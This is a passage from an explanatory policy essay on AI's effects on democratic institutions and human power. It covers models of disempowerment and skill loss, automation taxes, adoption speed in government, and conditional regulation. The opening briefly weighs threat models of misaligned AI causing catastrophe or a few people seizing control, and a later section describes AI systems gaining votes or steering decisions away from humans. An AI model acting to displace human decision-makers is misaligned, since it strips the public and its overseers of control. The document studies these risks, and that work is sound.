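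According to the notes, the most convincing versions of the hypothesis either need AI that does not do what people intend or end with a few people holding most of the power. The notes give a guess that everyone losing control, even though AI behaves well, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Torges (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. That figure assumes that superintelligent AI arrives this century and does what its controllers intend, and it rests largely on gut estimates.

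This objection is strong against the claim that all of humanity will lose control. But it offers little comfort to most people, since institutions that served 25 people would not serve everyone else.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) notes that humans will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments in many democracies treat them generously, which suggests that the vote can be enough to keep governments serving people. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, so their case does not show what would happen if hardly anyone worked.

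Kulveit and colleagues reply that people can keep the vote while it loses its influence. British officials still collect taxes in the name of a king who has no say in how much they collect. But people noticed when English kings lost power. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I, and James II fled an invasion. People who hold power usually fight to keep it, which supports the objection, though both kings lost.

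AI could strengthen either side of such a struggle. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, suggests that citizens could use it to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their past statements, which now takes time and expertise. Governments can use it to watch citizens. GeekWire's *Does AI bolster or undercut democracy?* argues that AI makes surveillance cheap, and cites research in which local unrest in China led to government purchases of AI.

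### Models and measurements

Testing the hypothesis requires measuring who has influence. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* explains that counting how many people use AI is inadequate, because the count does not separate uses that give people more control from uses that take it away. For example, a programmer who has AI write all her code may have more power over her work than before.

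*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) proposes counting the groups that can settle a decision. For example, if five people sit on a licensing board that decides by majority, any three can win a vote, so there are ten possible winning groups of three. If AI systems take two of the seats, only one of those ten groups is entirely human. If they take three, they can win without any human support.

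Moon and Boudreaux would track how many such groups exist, how large they are and who belongs to them. People's influence can shrink because fewer of them take part, AI systems gain votes, or AI decides which options reach the people who vote. At the extreme, one smallest group decides everything. The method would be easiest to apply to a board with written voting rules, and harder to apply to a minister who signs whatever an AI system recommends, because the minister formally still decides.

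*Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies disempowerment in individuals' real conversations with AI. It suggests that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win business while their human members let AI distort their values, important work could gradually stop reflecting what people want. But conversations cannot show whether a parliament or a court has stopped responding to the public.

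*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic way to restore it. People may be unable to restore their influence if they have lost the necessary skills. For example, a country could vote to take its tax office back from AI and then find that nobody knew how to run it.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) models how such skills might disappear. In the model, human ability holds up until AI capability reaches about 0.85 on the model's scale, then collapses and recovers extremely slowly. Requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI preserves most of their ability in the model. The paper cites doctors who used AI in colonoscopies for twelve weeks and then found 21% fewer precancerous growths without it. This is evidence that skills can fade quickly, but the sudden collapse is only a prediction.

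None of this work measures whether AI has made an institution less responsive to people. Researchers could start with agencies that already use AI to recommend decisions, and record how often staff overrule its recommendations, how often appeals succeed and how often the agency changes a rule after the public complains. If those figures fell while decisions stayed consistent, the agency would have become less responsive but no less predictable.

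## Whether slower adoption or faster reform protects stability

In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed an open letter calling on leaders to "build the incentives, guardrails, and institutions needed to steer AI". Some executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it too, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). The four-sentence letter sets out no design, timetable or budget for these institutions, so people who want to slow AI down and people who want governments to adopt it faster could both sign it.

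People disagree about where the damage to institutions comes from. Supporters of slower adoption think firms move too fast because other people bear part of the harm. Supporters of faster reform worry more about governments falling behind. Others think the worst mistakes will come from governments that regulate before they understand AI, or that have to improvise later because they did not prepare.

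### Giving displaced workers time

*Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) models an economy in which firms automate a job as soon as a machine becomes cheaper than a worker. Everyone eventually earns more, but displaced workers may first spend years on lower pay, with no insurance against the loss. The pace firms choose wastes no resources, and is too fast only because it puts a large loss on people who cannot easily bear it.

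In this model, workers whose jobs a machine could do can earn no more than the machine costs. If the machine does a year's work for $40,000, a 10% tax on it lets workers earn up to $44,000. Firms will then use slightly fewer machines, but they will first give up the ones that barely saved them money, so a small tax costs the economy little. Paying displaced workers directly would be better still, if officials could identify them. The United States has a programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade, but its payments rose by less than a cent for every dollar of pay that workers lost to trade.

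Lehr and Restrepo applied the model to American workers who had routine jobs in 1985. By 2007 their incomes had fallen 16% behind those of comparable workers. The model reproduces this gap if only 2.7% of the remaining workers moved to unaffected work each year. At that rate, ignoring retirements, half would still not have moved after about 26 years. In the model, the best policy would have been a tax on automation of 7.5–10% until 1995, declining afterward. It would have turned these workers' welfare loss of 1–3% into a gain of up to 1%.

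The model also applies to reforms. Colombia cut its effective tariffs by 37.5% in two years from 1990. Lehr and Restrepo calculated that the country should have kept a quarter of its original tariffs in 2000. The rapid cut would have been right only if about 20% of affected workers could change industry each year, and the real figure was about 3%.

They found no benefit from slowing technological progress itself because, unlike a tax, a delayed invention raises no money that the government can give to people. *Inefficient Automation* (2025) makes a stronger case for delay, finding that automation should be considerably slower than the market makes it, for the sake of efficiency as well as fairness. Displaced workers who cannot borrow need money now, and firms ignore this when they weigh present costs against future savings.

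Lehr and Restrepo's model contains no institutions that automation could damage, and including them would probably raise the optimal tax. For example, if ten times as many workers needed the same colleges and job centres, fewer than 2.7% might find new work each year. But a tax on firms would do little about the fastest changes so far, which come from individuals. A 10% tax would add $2 to a $20 chatbot subscription, which would deter few people from using a chatbot to sue a bank.

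### Waiting to learn whether a technology is harmful

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, gave a different reason to adopt slowly. In their model, a new technology improves faster than the old one but may turn out to be harmful, and some industries that adopt it will be unable to switch back. Their example is schools, which might find that chatbots harm learning but be unable to get rid of them.

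In their main illustration, the chance that the technology is harmful starts at 20%, and any harm takes an average of 20 years to appear. Each year without harm therefore lowers that chance, to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40, so it makes sense to let the safest industries adopt first and the rest follow.

Firms move faster than this because they consider only the harm they would suffer themselves. In the illustration, a firm that could do harm worth four times its output counts only half of that harm. The model's formulas then give these times for the whole economy to adopt the technology.

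| Yearly improvement in the new technology | Best time to full adoption | Time if firms decide |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | About 43 years | About 31 years |
| 3.8% | About 59 years | About 40 years |

A technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, but only if its possible harm exceeds its benefit. It does more harm if it goes wrong, and its benefits grow so quickly that a delay of a few years loses little by comparison. If the possible harm is smaller than the benefit, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

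A tax on using the technology could correct the pace. As a share of an industry's output, the right tax is

chance of harm × yearly rate at which harm appears × chance of being unable to go back × harm the firm ignores ÷ (discount rate − rate of improvement).

For the firm that ignores harm worth twice its output, with the slower-improving technology, the tax starts at 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 2 ÷ 0.014, or 71%. It falls to 30% after 20 quiet years and 12% after 40. The starting rate is far above Lehr and Restrepo's 10% because the assumed harm is much larger, and there is little evidence for that assumption. Acemoglu and Lensman started with a survey in which AI experts put the risk of an existential catastrophe at about 10%, doubled that figure to allow for lesser harms, and assumed that the damage would be one to five times output. They ask readers to treat the results with caution.

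A single tax rate cannot change which industries adopt AI first. Acemoglu and Lensman note that AI-written disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies, which might therefore be among the first to adopt the technology. A government could instead ban it in the most dangerous industries until a set date and let the others use it.

The closest this model comes to including institutions is harm to democracy, which it calculates by adding up the harm from each industry. In the earlier backlog example, two shocks did more damage if they arrived together. If AI affects institutions in the same way, each industry's tax should depend on how many others are changing at the same time, and governments should stagger the dates on which bans end. The model also counts no harm when the technology turns out to be safe. But in the example of the fifty organisations,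 each organisation's change burdened the others even if the new rules were good. Including that burden would justify a longer delay.

Other changes to the model would shorten the delay. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the dangers at the same rate no matter how little they use the technology. But a court may learn to handle AI-written complaints only by receiving them. And if AI spreads through firms as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, there is much less reason to hold it back.

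### When government falls behind

Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, believes that slowing AI down inside government would be dangerous. His *Ninety-five theses on AI* (2025) claims that adding layers of oversight to public-sector AI "tangibly raises the risk of systemic government failure", and gives a directive from President Biden's budget office as an example.

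Hammond argues in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) that institutions exist partly because it takes time and money to find people, bargain with them and check what they do. AI reduces both, and companies and individuals adopt it before governments do. Hammond expects agencies to then receive more lawsuits, applications and tax schemes than they can process, and people to turn to private alternatives. Hammond compares this to the taxi market in New York, where ride-hailing apps reduced taxis' share of for-hire trips from roughly 90% to 10% in about five years, and control of the market passed from a public commission to private companies. In Hammond's scenario for the 2030s, much the same happens to courts, schools and safety inspectors, and the federal government keeps only a few core functions.

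The rise in self-represented lawsuits is an early sign of the overload Hammond predicted, but it has not yet slowed those cases. The taxi example is also weaker evidence than it seems, because New York's government survived the decline of its taxi commission. Passengers could also switch to another service whenever they liked, while someone facing eviction or a criminal charge has no choice of court. If commercial disputes moved to private arbitration, the law might remain as predictable as ever for large companies while everyone else waited for the public courts.

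Restrictions may not be the main obstacle to AI adoption in government. Three administrations in a row have prioritized bringing AI into federal agencies, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*. Lewis (2026), in *AI in government*, blames rigid hierarchies, excessive caution and poor cooperation between departments, and warns that AI could worsen these problems unless the structure changes too.

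Hammond also wants structural change. In an interview for the Center for Humane Technology's *The Narrow Path*, he proposed a "jubilee" that would clear away regulations in most industries, together with stricter oversight of the companies developing the most powerful AI. He would let officials experiment first and write rules later, as a university might wait to see where students walk before it paves paths. He also warned that a government that adopts a technology a few years too early can get stuck with an inferior version.

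Reform uses up some of the predictability it is meant to protect. The court in the earlier example can decide 1,000 cases a year but receives 1,200. Suppose AI would let it decide 1,300, but it manages only 700 in the first year, while staff learn the system and judges settle what the new procedures mean. After one year the backlog is 500 instead of 200. After two years it is 400 with or without the reform, and after six the reformed court has cleared it. But if AI changes so fast that the court has to start again every two years, its backlog will grow as much as it would have without reform.

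A jubilee would put many agencies through that first year at the same time. A company halfway through a drug trial, for instance, would not know what evidence regulators would want at the end. Hammond had hoped that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk led in 2025, would push through reforms that ordinary politics blocked. He later called the results a "huge mixed bag" and credited DOGE with some useful modernisation. Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* is more critical.

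A government that adopts AI successfully may become dangerous in another way. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, warn that very capable AI could produce a state too weak to command respect or one strong enough to watch and control everyone. An agency that uses AI to answer letters faster reduces the risk of a weak state without adding much to the risk of a controlling one, but a police force that uses AI to follow people adds more to the risk of control.

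Agencies that start adopting AI early may also be able to do it more slowly. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* argues that agencies that put off AI now may have to adopt it in a rush during a crisis, with less time for testing and security. A reader objected in a comment that this was plausible but that the essay offered no evidence for it. The court example supports the essay's reasoning, since a court with no backlog can withstand a bad first year far more easily than one that is already years behind.

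### Preparing before deciding

A firm often does best to wait for more information before making an investment it cannot reverse, and much the same may be true of a government considering a law it cannot easily repeal. In *Radical Optionality*, the legal researchers Winter and Bullock (2026; Charlie Bullock, not Hammond's co-author Justin Bullock) recommend that governments avoid heavy regulation of AI for now and spend the time preparing to regulate it well. They cite a 1992 American law on home taping that personal computers made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed.

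Winter and Bullock argue that AI might transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, perhaps within ten years, and that nobody knows what such AI will be able to do. They add that governments will have to oversee it because of its military uses, and that building an agency that can do this competently takes years. They therefore want governments to hire experts, test advanced models, protect whistleblowers and require AI companies to report on risks. They estimate that one abandoned US reporting rule would have required about five companies to send an email every few months.

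The word "radical" refers to the budget. Winter and Bullock would spend almost any amount, because they think even a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing is worthwhile if it has a 5% chance of making such a large change go better. This argument holds only if the measure is unlikely to do harm. If it also had a 5% chance of making things worse by the same amount, the expected benefit would be zero, however much was at stake. Winter and Bullock accept that officials may misuse new powers, so they leave wider emergency powers off their list.

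Most of their proposals concern the companies that build AI. A better-informed AI agency might foresee a surge in lawsuits, but it could not appoint judges to hear them. Keeping the government's options open can also leave everyone else uncertain. If it promises to decide about AI once it knows more, firms and students have a reason to wait, as they do when a court ruling is pending.

### Changing rules without surprising people

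Governments can reduce this doubt by announcing in advance how a rule will change. Winter and Bullock suggest conditional rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs. For instance, a state could decide that if the typical wait for a hearing stays above a year for six months, small claims will move to a simpler procedure six months later. Anyone who follows the published waiting times could anticipate the change.

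A trigger works poorly if it measures the wrong thing. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a leading model based on an earlier one, whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions, because passing a new law can take many months. That would keep the rule relevant but make it harder for a company to know whether the rule will apply to it next year. The agency could reduce that uncertainty by publishing its method and reviewing the definition on fixed dates.

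People can plan more easily for a reform that starts on a fixed date than for one that starts when some condition is met. Under Lehr and Restrepo's formulas, the best policy is sometimes to keep an old tariff for a while before phasing it out, which amounts to announcing the reform early so that people can save or change jobs. But the date can arrive before anyone knows whether the change is wise.

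Governments can also combine the two by promising a minimum period of notice after a trigger. Suppose a clinic pays 90 for a machine that earns 40 a year. If a new rule bans the machine after one year, the clinic loses 50. If clinics are guaranteed at least three years' notice, the machine will earn at least 120 however soon the trigger comes, so the clinic can buy it without guessing when that will be.

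Announcing rule changes years in advance works only if people believe the government will keep to the schedule. The European Commission has proposed delaying parts of the AI Act, so companies may be slower to prepare for the next deadline. Governments also need an exception for emergencies, because three years' notice is too long if a medical AI system is killing patients. Each time a government uses the exception for something less urgent, people have less reason to trust its promise of notice.

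### The dispute over open-ended change

Triggers and notice periods help only if there is time to use them. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, and David Manheim disagree about how much rapid change people can handle. Toner's *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025) draws on Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*, which contrasts stasis, "a regulated, engineered world", with dynamism, "a world of constant creation, discovery, and competition" (quoted in AEI's *Progress and Its Enemies*). Postrel prefers dynamism, and Toner thinks some AI safety proposals lean too far towards stasis, for example by leaving AI in the hands of a few closely supervised companies. Toner supports some caution before companies release their most advanced models openly, but as a narrow exception.

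Postrel's dynamism still needs rules that let people make and enforce lasting commitments. Within that framework, they can write more detailed rules of their own and see which work best. Manheim replied that rapid technological change undermines this framework by making cooperation harder. Competing sets of rules also take time to develop, and a new technology may make them obsolete before anyone learns which was best.

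Manheim would remove many of the obstacles to more housing and cheaper energy, because people can mostly foresee how these would change their lives. Other technologies have effects that nobody plans for. In his example, cars let young couples get away from watchful neighbours, which helped change sexual morals. He expects AI to have many more such effects and thinks society as a whole should decide whether to build AI that is smarter than people. He does not explain how society would decide, or what would happen if countries reached different answers.

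Institutions' experience so far gives some support to both Toner and Manheim. The STOC conference rewrote its rules within a year of a flood of AI-assisted papers, as Toner might hope. But its committee controls those rules, and researchers who dislike them can submit their work elsewhere. Manheim's worry is more convincing for institutions like the federal courts, which cannot create new judgeships for themselves and which defendants cannot leave.

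Manheim thought that he and Toner might not really disagree, since both want people to be free to experiment within dependable rules. But he argued that freedom for AI companies can conflict with freedom for everyone else. When a company experiments by releasing a stronger chatbot, a university that has to redesign its exams again as a result has less time for its own experiments.
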